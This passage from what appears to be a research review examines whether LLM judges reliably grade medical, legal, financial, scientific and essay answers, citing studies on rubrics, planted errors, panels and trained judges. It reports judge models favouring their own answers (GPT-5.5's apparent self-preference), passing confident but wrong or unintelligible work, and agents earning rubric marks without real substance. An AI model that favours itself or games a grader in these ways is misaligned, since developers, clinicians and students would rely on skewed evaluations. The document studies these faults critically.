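The test is limited because nobody checked that o3's original answers were free of errors, and real mistakes may differ from planted ones. The results also depend on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4.1's paired AUROC rose to 0.66 when the errors were planted in answers written by OpenBioLLM 70B, a much weaker model. Those answers were less than half as long as o3's, which explained part of the difference. A single dangerous mistake may therefore be hardest to detect with a rubric when the answer is long and otherwise good.

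### Targeted criteria and web searches

One way to cover unforeseen errors is to add a criterion for each type of error. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 descriptions into criteria worth −7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. GPT-4.1 flagged 91% of invented evidence, 86% of excessive urgency and 62% of wrong treatments, but only 31% of dosage errors, 17% of wrong thresholds and 2% of omissions. The judges of clinical notes were also poor at detecting omissions.

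Most of these criteria had an apparent false-alarm rate below 2% on the original answers, but the criterion for failing to seek information flagged about 45% of them. The criterion for invented evidence also led GPT-4.1 to flag real studies. When the researchers replaced 30 invented studies with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 called 29 of the real studies fabricated, often because their dates seemed to lie in the future. It also called 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024 fabricated. It was evidently reacting more to the presence of a specific citation than to whether the study existed.

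The researchers also tried giving the judge outside evidence. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched the web for each and decided whether the results supported it. They tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, excluding pairs where the planted error was an omission, because a missing statement can't be looked up. GPT-4.1 extracted the error as a claim in 89% of pairs and found it unsupported in 88% of those, so it caught about 78% of these errors, which the rubrics had missed, and about 83% of the dosage errors among them.

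GPT-4.1 also raised many false alarms. It found the original wording unsupported in 55% of pairs, so the flag rates for the two versions differed by only about 22 percentage points. Some of those warnings may have been correct, since the original answers could contain errors, but the researchers didn't check them. A more reliable medical source might help. The researchers considered MedScore, which can check claims against a medical library, but it produced about 170 claims per answer and was too expensive to run. A hospital could use web searches to direct a specialist to suspicious claims, but not to reject answers automatically.

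### Writing the rubric after the outcome is known

Knowing what happened to a patient can help a rubric's author write better criteria. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) split each hospital admission record into an earlier and a later part. The model being tested saw only the earlier part and had to answer a question about diagnosis, treatment, procedures or how to act under uncertainty. Another model read the whole record, including what the care team did next, and wrote the question, a reference answer and a rubric for that patient.

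Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors reviewed the rubrics. They accepted 89% of the criteria as suitable, reworded 1.5% and added a few, all about accuracy. The family doctors didn't reword or add any criteria, which could mean that the rubrics were good or that the doctors didn't look for gaps.

The physicians then graded answers with the criteria, as did the judge, Qwen3-32B. Agreement depended on what a criterion measured.

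| Type of criterion | Kappa between judge and physicians |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.53 |
| Completeness | 0.46 |
| Following instructions | 0.39 |
| Awareness of context | 0.37 |
| Communication | 0.24 |

The judge did best on accuracy, where a criterion can name a fact to look for. Communication depends more on taste, and specialists want different things from an answer. Kappa can also fall when one verdict is rare, so the low kappa for communication may partly reflect a shortage of failures. The judge gave the model's answers an average of 90% for communication on the full test.

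The judge's overall kappa with the physicians was 0.42, which Nagar and colleagues call "substantial" but which is "moderate" on the scale they cite. The physicians' kappa with one another was 0.70, so knowing the outcome and tailoring every criterion to the patient didn't bring the judge close to a physician's level of agreement.

The researchers also used the rubric scores to train a model, CLR-voyance-8B. It scored 85% on the rubrics, compared with 78% for GPT-5, and its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. In blind comparisons between the two, the orthopaedic surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B's answers 86% of the time, but the family doctors only 48% of the time. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, while the family doctors wanted the main point first and fewer unnecessary tests. Training on a rubric that awards points for each item mentioned can lead a model to write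 long lists, whether or not the specialist wants them.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric?

A judge can grade a response against the whole rubric in one request or use a separate request for each criterion. HealthBench uses separate requests, while the CLR-voyance judge receives the whole rubric at once. Separate requests should reduce the halo effect, because the judge doesn't see its verdict on one criterion when it grades the next. They also take more computation, although Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises far less than the number of requests.

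Their study compared LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. The three low-priced LLM judges graded 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion from seven benchmarks, of which only HealthBench was medical. They graded the pairs both separately and with the whole rubric in view. Both methods led to the same main conclusions, that decision models could often replace the LLM judges at much lower cost and that both kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes.

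The conclusions concerned how the LLM judges compared with decision models, so this doesn't show that the two methods are equally accurate. But separate grading evidently didn't remove the judges' shared errors, just as it hadn't kept the scores for different criteria distinct in the study by Feuer and colleagues. Splitting a rubric into separate requests leaves a vague criterion just as vague, whereas the fact-by-fact checks that helped with clinical notes also made the questions more specific.

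### Can a model write the rubric?

Case-specific rubrics are expensive if clinicians write them all. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, the study that compared seven versions of a note-writing agent, put the cost at about $29.50 per rubric, for 18 minutes of a clinician's time. OpenAI's o3 wrote one for about 2 cents. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each of the 823 cases, and o3 wrote a third. The same LLM judge then used all three to score ten notes per case from each version of the agent.

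For the first four versions, o3's rubrics were a poor substitute for clinicians' rubrics. The median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between rankings from two clinicians' rubrics, and 0.34 to 0.44 between rankings from a clinician's rubric and o3's. The difference disappeared in the last three versions, mostly because the rankings from different clinicians' rubrics agreed less as the notes improved.

The study's suggestion that the model-written rubrics improved is doubtful, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the researchers reused it for every version while the notes changed.

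The rankings came from applying the rubrics, since the clinicians did not rank all ten notes themselves. Because one judge applied every rubric, any bias in that judge, such as scoring longer notes higher, could make the rankings more alike. Two rubrics can also produce the same ranking while both miss the same dangerous error. The study measured how faithfully notes recorded a consultation. It did not test clinical reasoning or add deliberate errors to the notes.

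The clinicians' rubrics had passed a strict check that o3's had not. Each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes, then wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed. With the accepted rubrics, the best note typically scored 83 points higher than the worst on a 100-point scale, partly because the researchers had discarded the rubrics that failed to separate the two.

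Expertise alone doesn't guarantee a usable rubric. Nearly half the time, the judge couldn't reliably reproduce the best and worst notes chosen by the clinician who wrote the rubric, either because the criteria missed what the clinician cared about or because the notes were too similar. A developer could easily repeat this check and apply it to model-written rubrics too. A clinician would then only have to choose the best and worst notes, which takes less work than writing the criteria. Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing agent, funded the study and employed several of its authors, so an independent test on another company's system would be valuable.

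## Does a medical model, a stronger model or a panel make a better judge?

Besides changing a judge's rubric or prompt, a developer can choose a model with medical training, train a model to grade, pay for a stronger model or have several models vote.

### Models with medical training

Few researchers choose medical models as judges. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 43 used judges with no medical specialisation.

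The evidence gives little reason to use a medical model as the judge. Ajmal and colleagues tested whether a medical model would be stricter. HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, a medical model, approved every failed answer it scored, while GPT-4o mini, a general model, approved the fewest. GPT-4o mini was also better at diagnosing the cases, so the gap may reflect general ability more than any effect of medical training.

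MedGemma 27B can be compared more cleanly with Gemma 3 27B, the general model Google adapted to make it. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had both models grade 840 model-written medical texts on a four-level scale of risk to the patient. They measured agreement with physicians' grades using F1, which combines the share of texts at a given level that the judge finds with the share of its verdicts at that level that match the physicians'. MedGemma scored 48.2% and Gemma 45.9%. MedGemma's biggest lead, 6 points, was on answers to questions about medicines, where the judge had no source text and had to rely on its own knowledge.

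By contrast, Gemma was a better judge than MedGemma in Ghafouri's test of clinical agents, where the judge could check the patient's record. Gemma was one of the two best judges, while MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

Results for OpenBioLLM 70B are just as mixed. DeLucia and colleagues cite a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which the model agreed with experts about missing content in 89% of answers. But in their own test, DeLucia and colleagues found that the general model GPT-5 Mini was better at recognising incomplete answers.

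Size can't fully explain these results, because HuatuoGPT-o1 8B approved more failures than two other models of the same size, and MedGemma is as large as Gemma. The tuning data is a more likely cause. Medical tuning mainly teaches a model to answer questions, and a model can learn a lot of pharmacology from correct answers without seeing a wrong one marked down.

Medical tuning may also weaken a model's ability to follow grading instructions. HuatuoGPT-o1 8B returned no valid score for 4 of the 142 failures, and in the Essen audit, MedGemma changed its verdicts more often than any other judge when the answers were reordered. Neither fault has much to do with medical knowledge. But the audit didn't include Gemma, so it can't show that medical tuning made MedGemma more sensitive to order. Giving Gemma and MedGemma the same non-medical grading task would be a simple test.

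### Training a model to judge

Aali and colleagues also trained models specifically to grade, using a method they call MedVAL, which needs no physician labels for training. GPT-4o wrote two outputs for each of 2,000 inputs, such as radiology reports and patients' questions. One output was meant to be sound, and the other had an intended risk level, from no meaningful errors to errors likely to cause harm.

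GPT-4o then graded both versions, and the researchers kept the example only if the grades were close to the intended levels. On a scale from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk), let d be the intended risk of the second version, and let c and f be GPT-4o's grades for the first and second versions:

match = 1 − [c² + (f − d)² + (f − c − d)²] / 6

The cut-off for the match was 0.9, which left 1,131 examples. Suppose GPT-4o plants a moderate-risk error (d = 0.67) and grades the sound version 0. If it grades the faulty version 0.33, the match is 0.96 and the example is kept. If it misses the error and grades the faulty version 0, the match is 0.85 and the example is dropped. The filter therefore removes cases where GPT-4o failed to plant the error, but it also removes serious errors that GPT-4o planted and then missed, which a new judge most needs to learn to catch.

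The researchers trained five models on the remaining examples. The table shows how well each model separated texts that physicians had graded unsafe (moderate or high risk) from those they had graded safe. The last column is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Judge | Unsafe texts flagged, before and after training | Safe texts flagged, before and after | Difference, before and after |
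|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% → 92% | 4% → 44% | 0.05 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% → 79% | 35% → 21% | 0.32 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% → 84% | 36% → 25% | 0.50 → 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% → 85% | 19% → 17% | 0.59 → 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 79% | 14% → 9% | 0.70 → 0.70 |

Aali and colleagues report that the average F1 for this task rose from 66% to 83%. Most of that rise comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which had flagged almost nothing before training. Without that model, the average rose from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o gained nothing overall, since it raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe texts.

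The smaller models improved mainly because they had a stronger teacher. When Qwen3 4B was trained on its own filtered examples, its F1 on the four risk levels rose only from 42.8% to 43.3%. Training on GPT-4o's examples raised it to 52.7%, above the 48.2% of MedGemma, a model almost seven times as large. Training a small model to judge therefore helped more than training a large one on medicine. The small model probably also learned to miss some of the problems that GPT-4o misses.

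The test may overstate MedVAL's performance because the test texts contained errors planted with the same instructions used for the training examples. However, the physicians graded whatever errors they found, and the average gains extended to three kinds of text absent from training. On MEDEC, a separate test of medical error detection, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.3%, but GPT-4o mini's rose by only 1.1 points.

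Another option is to train a judge on specialists' ratings, but specialists can supply only a limited number. Croxford and colleagues trained two open models on physicians' scores, and neither performed as well as o3-mini, which had no such training.

### Judging each step of the reasoning

MedVAL grades a finished text, but reasoning can go wrong halfway through. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give a whole answer one score, from process reward models, which score each step. They are called reward models because their scores are used to train other models. Med-PRM, which Yun and colleagues released in 2025, is a process reward model for medicine.

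According to *MedPRMBench* (2026), this kind of judge learns from reasoning divided into steps, each labelled plus for correct or minus for incorrect. It then estimates the probability of a plus after each step of a new answer, and a step counts as wrong if that probability is below 0.5.

For the newborn with a blocked gut, such a judge might give 0.95 to "the vomit contains no bile", 0.90 to "the blockage is probably above the point where bile enters" and 0.20 to "so the third part of the duodenum is blocked". A developer could see from these scores where the reasoning failed, which they could not tell from a single low score for the answer.

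Med-PRM receives a fixed set of retrieved documents before it starts grading, so it may have no evidence on a disease that first comes up partway through the reasoning. Medical judges of this type also usually return only scores, so a physician can see which step the judge rejected but not why.

### Stronger models

Much of the published evidence concerns GPT-4o or small open models, but a June 2026 study by Feng, Patel and colleagues, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, tested three leading models of the time as judges. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. Without knowing which system had written each answer, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease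 of verification and completeness.

The three general models then judged the same pairs. They generally agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. The four systems form six pairs of systems for each of the five qualities, or 30 in total. Random rankings would put 15 of these in the specialists' order on average. The last column is calculated from the average tau, assuming no systems tied.

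| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with specialists | Pairs in the specialists' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |

Tau can penalise a judge heavily for a trivial error here, because some systems were almost tied. On accuracy, Claude's losses exceeded its wins by 1.5 percentage points and Gemini's by 2.1, so reversing those two would lower a judge's tau by a third of a point. GPT-5.5's result as a judge is harder to explain by near-ties, because the specialists ranked its answers last on all five qualities, while it rated them much more highly.

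The judges might have done better with more help, since they had a short prompt, no reference answers and a setting that kept reasoning to a minimum. The specialists' ranking is also open to question. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers work for it, and only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the evaluation.

More expensive models can make the same mistakes as cheaper ones. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 84 confident but wrong verdicts from a decision model, all on non-medical answers. The low-priced LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. The same companies' higher-priced models did so 95% of the time. But for Google and DeepSeek, the higher-priced model was the older one, so price was an imperfect guide to strength.

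Reasoning seems to help most when the judge would otherwise do none. In Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes, it helped the judge detect omissions. Rao and Callison-Burch started with judges that already reasoned, and increasing their reasoning effort hardly changed the errors they shared with the decision model.

### Does a judge need to be able to solve the case?

A model that can diagnose a patient should be better at recognising a wrong diagnosis. This was consistent with the results for GPT-4o mini and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, where the model that was better at diagnosis was also the stricter judge, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

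A judge may know enough to solve a problem but fail to use that knowledge when judging answers to it. In the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve.

Researchers could test this directly by having each judge diagnose a set of cases before seeing anyone else's answers. They could then compare how often it misjudges answers to the cases it solved and to the cases it didn't. They would need to account for difficulty, because easy cases are easier both to solve and to judge.

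### When does voting help?

A panel of judges can correct an error only if most of its members don't make it. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the judges always make the same errors, it stays at 20%.

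Real panels fall in between. Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time, 10% of answers mislead every judge, and the judges err independently on the rest. A panel of three is then wrong 13.1% of the time. Adding judges brings the rate closer to 10%, but never below it.

Voting can make a panel less accurate than a single judge. If each judge is wrong 60% of the time on a certain kind of answer, a majority of three independent judges is wrong 64.8% of the time. GPT-4o mini approved 97% of the answers with faulty differential reasoning, so a panel of similar judges would probably approve nearly all of them.

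Models from the same family are especially likely to share errors. Li, Akhtar and colleagues explain that these models have the same gaps because they learn from the same data, so a GPT judge may overlook mistakes GPT models tend to make. Using different companies' models doesn't remove the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch combined judges from several companies, and no panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. In Ghafouri's test, a vote among six judges raised discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to 0.85.

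The best single judge is a demanding standard for a panel, because a developer can identify that judge only by checking all the candidates against specialists. Without that check, a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad judge. The protection is limited, however. In the study by Feng and colleagues, a panel of only three models, including GPT-5.5, did much worse than Gemini alone.

### Panels in clinical studies

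A panel worked well in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, where ten LLM judges decided whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. For summaries from a system built on GPT-4o, the panel's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.92), well above that of any single judge. A single physician's kappa was 0.67. The narrow question may have helped because it left little room for any shared taste in prose to affect the judges' answers. More of their errors may therefore have been random, and voting can remove random errors.

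Results are less clear for broader ratings. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on 35 medical benchmarks, and used a jury of three models to score answers on the 13 that required free text.

Bedi and colleagues checked the jury against clinicians on 56 answers from two of those benchmarks. The table gives intraclass correlations. ROUGE-L is a simple program that measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer.

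| Answers | Jury and clinicians | ROUGE-L and clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 31 notes of consultations | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to health questions | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

Fifty-six answers are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians. The 95% interval for the jury's overall agreement with clinicians runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On the consultation notes, the jury agreed with clinicians less than the word-matching program did, although the intervals overlap widely. The researchers also rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them, so rating every answer too highly would not have lowered the jury's measured agreement. They did not report how well each juror did alone, so the gain from using three is unknown.

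*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a larger panel and combined its scores differently. Fifteen models each played a doctor who questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and made a diagnosis. The panel of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored each consultation on seven criteria, including history-taking, choice of tests and acknowledgement of uncertainty. For each criterion, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the other three (a trimmed mean).

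If five judges give 3, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, is 7.7, while the ordinary mean is 7.0. One unusually harsh judge therefore has little effect on the trimmed mean. But if three of the five judges are too lenient, at least one of their inflated scores will still be counted.

The panel's scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 with those of three human experts, two of them licensed physicians. This is strong evidence that the panel ranked consultations in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low overall. Tang and colleagues did not compare the panel with a single judge either.

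To prevent self-preference, the study used judges that were not among the models being tested. However, four of the five judges came from the same companies as models in the test. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to grade Claude Sonnet 4.

### How can researchers detect self-preference?

A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores may be right, because its answers may be the best. To separate self-preference from real quality, researchers need specialists' scores for the same answers:

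self-preference = (judge's score for its own answers − judge's score for others' answers) − (specialists' score for the judge's answers − specialists' score for others' answers)

The judge and the specialists must use the same scale. If the judge rates its own answers 10 points above the others and the specialists rate them 8 points above, self-preference accounts for 2 of those 10 points.

Feng and colleagues had the specialist ratings needed for this comparison, and their results point to self-preference in GPT-5.5, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Hiding which model wrote each answer did not prevent it. But GPT-5.5 may simply have preferred brevity, since its answers were shorter in 83% of comparisons. Specialists disliked its short answers, and when its answer was longer, its wins and losses on accuracy were almost equal. Comparing its verdicts on its own short answers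 with those on equally short answers from other models would help to distinguish self-preference from a preference for brevity.

Researchers can also check whether a judge's mistakes favour one source. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, an LLM judge assessed diagnoses from human participants and from MIRA, an AI agent. A physician who didn't know the source of each diagnosis agreed with the judge in 96.5% of 200 cases. For 37 patients diagnosed by both sources, the researchers found no sign that the judge's errors favoured either.

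That test could hardly have detected a bias. At a 3.5% disagreement rate, the judge would make only two or three errors across the 74 diagnoses. Even if all three favoured the AI, a result that lopsided would have a 25% probability of occurring by chance. Good judges make few mistakes, so this kind of test needs many more cases.

### Two judges of vascular medicine

In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) tested whether two LLM judges would apply a rubric the same way. Four models answered 40 invented cases about treating diseased blood vessels, including which device to use. Two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, then scored every answer from 0 to 2 on six criteria, for a maximum of 480 points per model.

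| Model that answered | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 (95%) | 409 (85%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 (92%) | 446 (93%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 (90%) | 273 (57%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 (56%) | 301 (63%) |

Each judge ranked the other's answers above its own and gave its own answers fewer points than the other judge did, so neither showed obvious self-preference. But no specialist scored the answers, so we can't tell from the study what scores they deserved. If Claude's answers deserved only 400 points, for example, the 441 it gave them would still be too high.

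The judges' scores for individual cases had an intraclass correlation of only 0.15 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.30). This figure is less certain than the totals because the researchers had not kept GPT-4o's case-by-case scores for two of the models and reconstructed them from totals. But the correlations for the two models with complete records were even lower, at 0.05 and 0.03.

The judges disagreed most about Gemini, by 158 points. In 15 cases, Gemini had given advice that belonged to a different case. Claude tended to credit such answers for sound medical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost no points. Fifteen answers are worth up to 180 points, so these mix-ups could account for most of the gap.

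Dinc and Ardic consider both approaches defensible, because one measures medical knowledge and the other measures whether the advice fits the patient. For a tool that advises on real patients, GPT-4o's approach is clearly safer, since a well-argued plan that does not fit the patient could cause serious harm. The rubric did not specify which approach to use, and averaging the two judges' scores would have given Gemini 73%, which neither approach supports.

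## Do the same weaknesses appear in law, finance, science and education?

In law, as in the vascular cases, an answer can be well reasoned but address the wrong question. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes about public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a set case. The official exam committee and GPT-4o each graded the judgments, and GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

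| Model | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (11 billion parameters) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed, but GPT-4o would have passed them easily. GPT-4o also gave Bielik's judgment, which the committee found close to unintelligible, nearly the same score as the other two models' judgments.

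Several of the committee's objections were about confusing closely related legal concepts. Bielik confused a ban on adding documents after the deadline with the question of whether the offer met the contract's requirements. GPT-4.1 failed to distinguish an offer's content from its supporting documents, so it discussed a problem that wasn't in the case. GPT-4o largely overlooked such faults. The judgments also looked legally sound to the committee members at first, but they changed their minds on closer reading.

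Three answers is a very small sample, and because all three were bad, the study can't show whether GPT-4o would have given a good judgment a higher score.

### A legal judge that matched the experts

*LEXam* (2025) reports a much better result on law exams from the University of Zurich. GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 each scored every answer against a professor's reference answer, and the lowest score counted. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training had refined the prompt, which instructed the models to penalise invented or incorrect citations.

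Three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by 1.95 points on average, and their weighted kappa was 0.49. For each expert, the researchers checked whether the expert's score or the model judge's was closer to the average of the other two experts. The model judge was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. This is good evidence that it could replace one of these experts, although experts who differ by about two points out of ten set a modest standard.

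Both legal judges had a reference, so the reference alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The choice of model can't explain it either, because GPT-4o also passed the replacement test on its own, even though it was the most generous of the four judges compared. The *LEXam* prompt told the judge to penalise citation errors, which were among the faults GPT-4o missed in the Polish judgments. The Polish task was also harder to grade, since each answer was a complete judgment. Running the *LEXam* prompt on the Polish judgments would help to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the task's difficulty.

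Other legal studies give mixed results. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers rated GPT-4.1 mini significantly above Gemini 2.0 Flash for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The LLM judge found almost no difference and gave Gemini a slightly higher average score.

Language may matter too. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) compared three judge models' scores with legal experts' scores for sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 Chinese cases. Qwen3-32B's agreement with the experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another. GPT-4o did worse, possibly because it had learned from less Chinese legal text. But Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family as Qwen3-32B, had extracted the factors, so self-preference could have influenced Qwen3-32B's scores. The study also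 reports that every correlation was statistically significant, but with 200 cases even a correlation of 0.19 would be significant.

Agreement also varies by criterion. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 model-written appeal judgments. Their scores correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. This is surprising, because clinical LLM judges did well at checking facts against a record. The LLM judge may have checked facts poorly, or most of the appeal judgments may have been about equally faithful to the facts, leaving little variation to measure.

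### Investment decisions

Finance has an additional problem because a sound investment can lose money and returns may take years to arrive. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) studied how LLM judges grade the reasons for an investment before anyone knows the result. Four AI agents made 1,000 simulated cryptocurrency trading decisions and explained each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

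The average weighted kappa between judges was 0.72 for overall scores and 0.76 for position sizing, but only 0.20 for constraint awareness (whether the agent respected its limits on cash, exposure and borrowing). Position sizing and constraint awareness are closely related, so the low figure is probably partly due to how the rubric defined constraint awareness.

The researchers rewrote that criterion so that full marks required explicit arithmetic comparing the agent's cash, position and borrowing with the numerical limits. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 explanations using the new wording, the average score it gave fell by 0.42 points, the scores became more spread out, and Qwen3-235B replaced Claude as the top agent. Under the old wording, agents had apparently earned marks for discussing the limits, whether or not they did the sums. Only one judge used the new wording, so we don't know whether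 it would make the judges agree more.

Chang and colleagues also wrote 50 long, confident but wrong explanations and 50 short, correct ones. The judges gave the wrong ones an average score of 1.44 and the correct ones 1.54, compared with 4.35 for the agents' own explanations. The researchers conclude that the judges heavily penalise explanations shorter than about 60 words.

Their other results don't fit that conclusion. Gemini wrote 84% of its explanations in fewer than 60 words, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-235B rarely or never did, yet the three agents' average scores were within 0.03 points of one another. If shortness alone lowered a score by 2.81 points, Gemini's average should have been more than two points lower than the others'. Something else about the 50 short explanations must have contributed. For example, the researchers had written them without hedging, and one of the six criteria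 was how they handled uncertainty.

No financial analyst rated the explanations, so the study shows where the judges agree but not where they are right. Chang and colleagues argue that analysts would be no better a standard because they can't foresee returns either. That argument is reasonable for judging the quality of an investment, but an analyst or a simple program could check whether a trade breaks a cash limit.

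### Scientific and professional work

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Experts wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each of 80 tasks, then marked whether three models' reports met them. To meet one finance criterion, a report had to state that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt the fund's credit rating. The LLM judge was given the report and one criterion at a time, but not the original task.

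Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 78.2%. GPT-4.1, answering yes or no without reasoning, scored 75.4%. The overall score is the judge's F1 minus a penalty for treating some models' reports more favourably than others. More reasoning usually made a judge agree more with the experts but also increased its bias, generally in favour of OpenAI's o3.

Three experts agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,127 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.91. That figure isn't directly comparable with the judges' scores. But if about half the criteria were met, it would mean that two experts gave the same verdict 96% of the time, so the judges probably fell well short of the experts.

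Experts agree much less when they compare whole pieces of work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing spreadsheets, slide decks and reports. Experts in each occupation saw the request and its reference files, and took over an hour on average to compare the results. A model that OpenAI trained to make the same kind of pairwise comparison agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

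These figures resemble GPT-4's results with dietitians. The difference in accuracy is larger than the five-point gap in agreement. Under the assumptions used earlier for the dietitians and psychologists, each expert would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. Some of the disagreement must be about taste, since the experts also considered style and layout. OpenAI still recommends expert grading and doesn't provide automated grades for every task.

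Neither study tested whether a judge could tell the right statement from a similar one. Zhu did, using the short science answers described earlier. When an answer lacked a required point, 65% of the time it made a related but different statement instead, and the rest of the time it left the point out. One answer about refrigerators should have said that the coolant absorbs heat as it evaporates, but it said that evaporation releases heat into the interior. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly rejected that statement, but it also credited the answer with an expansion valve that it never mentioned. The published error rate combines replaced points with missing ones, so it doesn't show which kind caused more errors.

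### Twelve judges of student essays

Education has the most thorough test of judges outside medicine, *LLM Judges as Raters*, which fixed its hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, was unavailable because its provider withdrew access during the study.

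The judges differed most in how harshly they scored overall. On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose a judge by correlation would not notice the difference.

Two trained people had scored each English essay, and their average scores differed by only about 1% of the scale. The model judges varied in severity 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters did. Differences this large could change whether students pass. On one English test, where 4 out of 6 was a pass, 66% of all the essays passed with one human rater but failed with the median judge. Only 4% passed with that rater but failed with the other human rater.

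Repeating the scoring didn't make the judges accurate. Nine of the twelve were consistent enough after one run, and the others after two. But on three of the four English tests, even the best judge's error was at least as large as the difference between the two human raters.

All five changes of model version also shifted the scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A school that switched versions between two exams could mistake the shift for a change in its students' writing.

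The study also qualifies the finding that judges overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones. Some essays get an unusually high human score by luck, and even a perfect judge would appear to underrate them. To remove this effect, the study sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained on two of the four tests, disappeared on one and reversed on the other.

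### Is the halo effect worse in judges than in people?

The essay study at first suggested that the halo effect was stronger in model judges than in human raters. It measured the effect as the correlation that remained between a rater's scores on different criteria after accounting for the essay's overall quality. This correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained human raters. But the judges scored Portuguese essays, while the human raters scored English essays with a different rubric.

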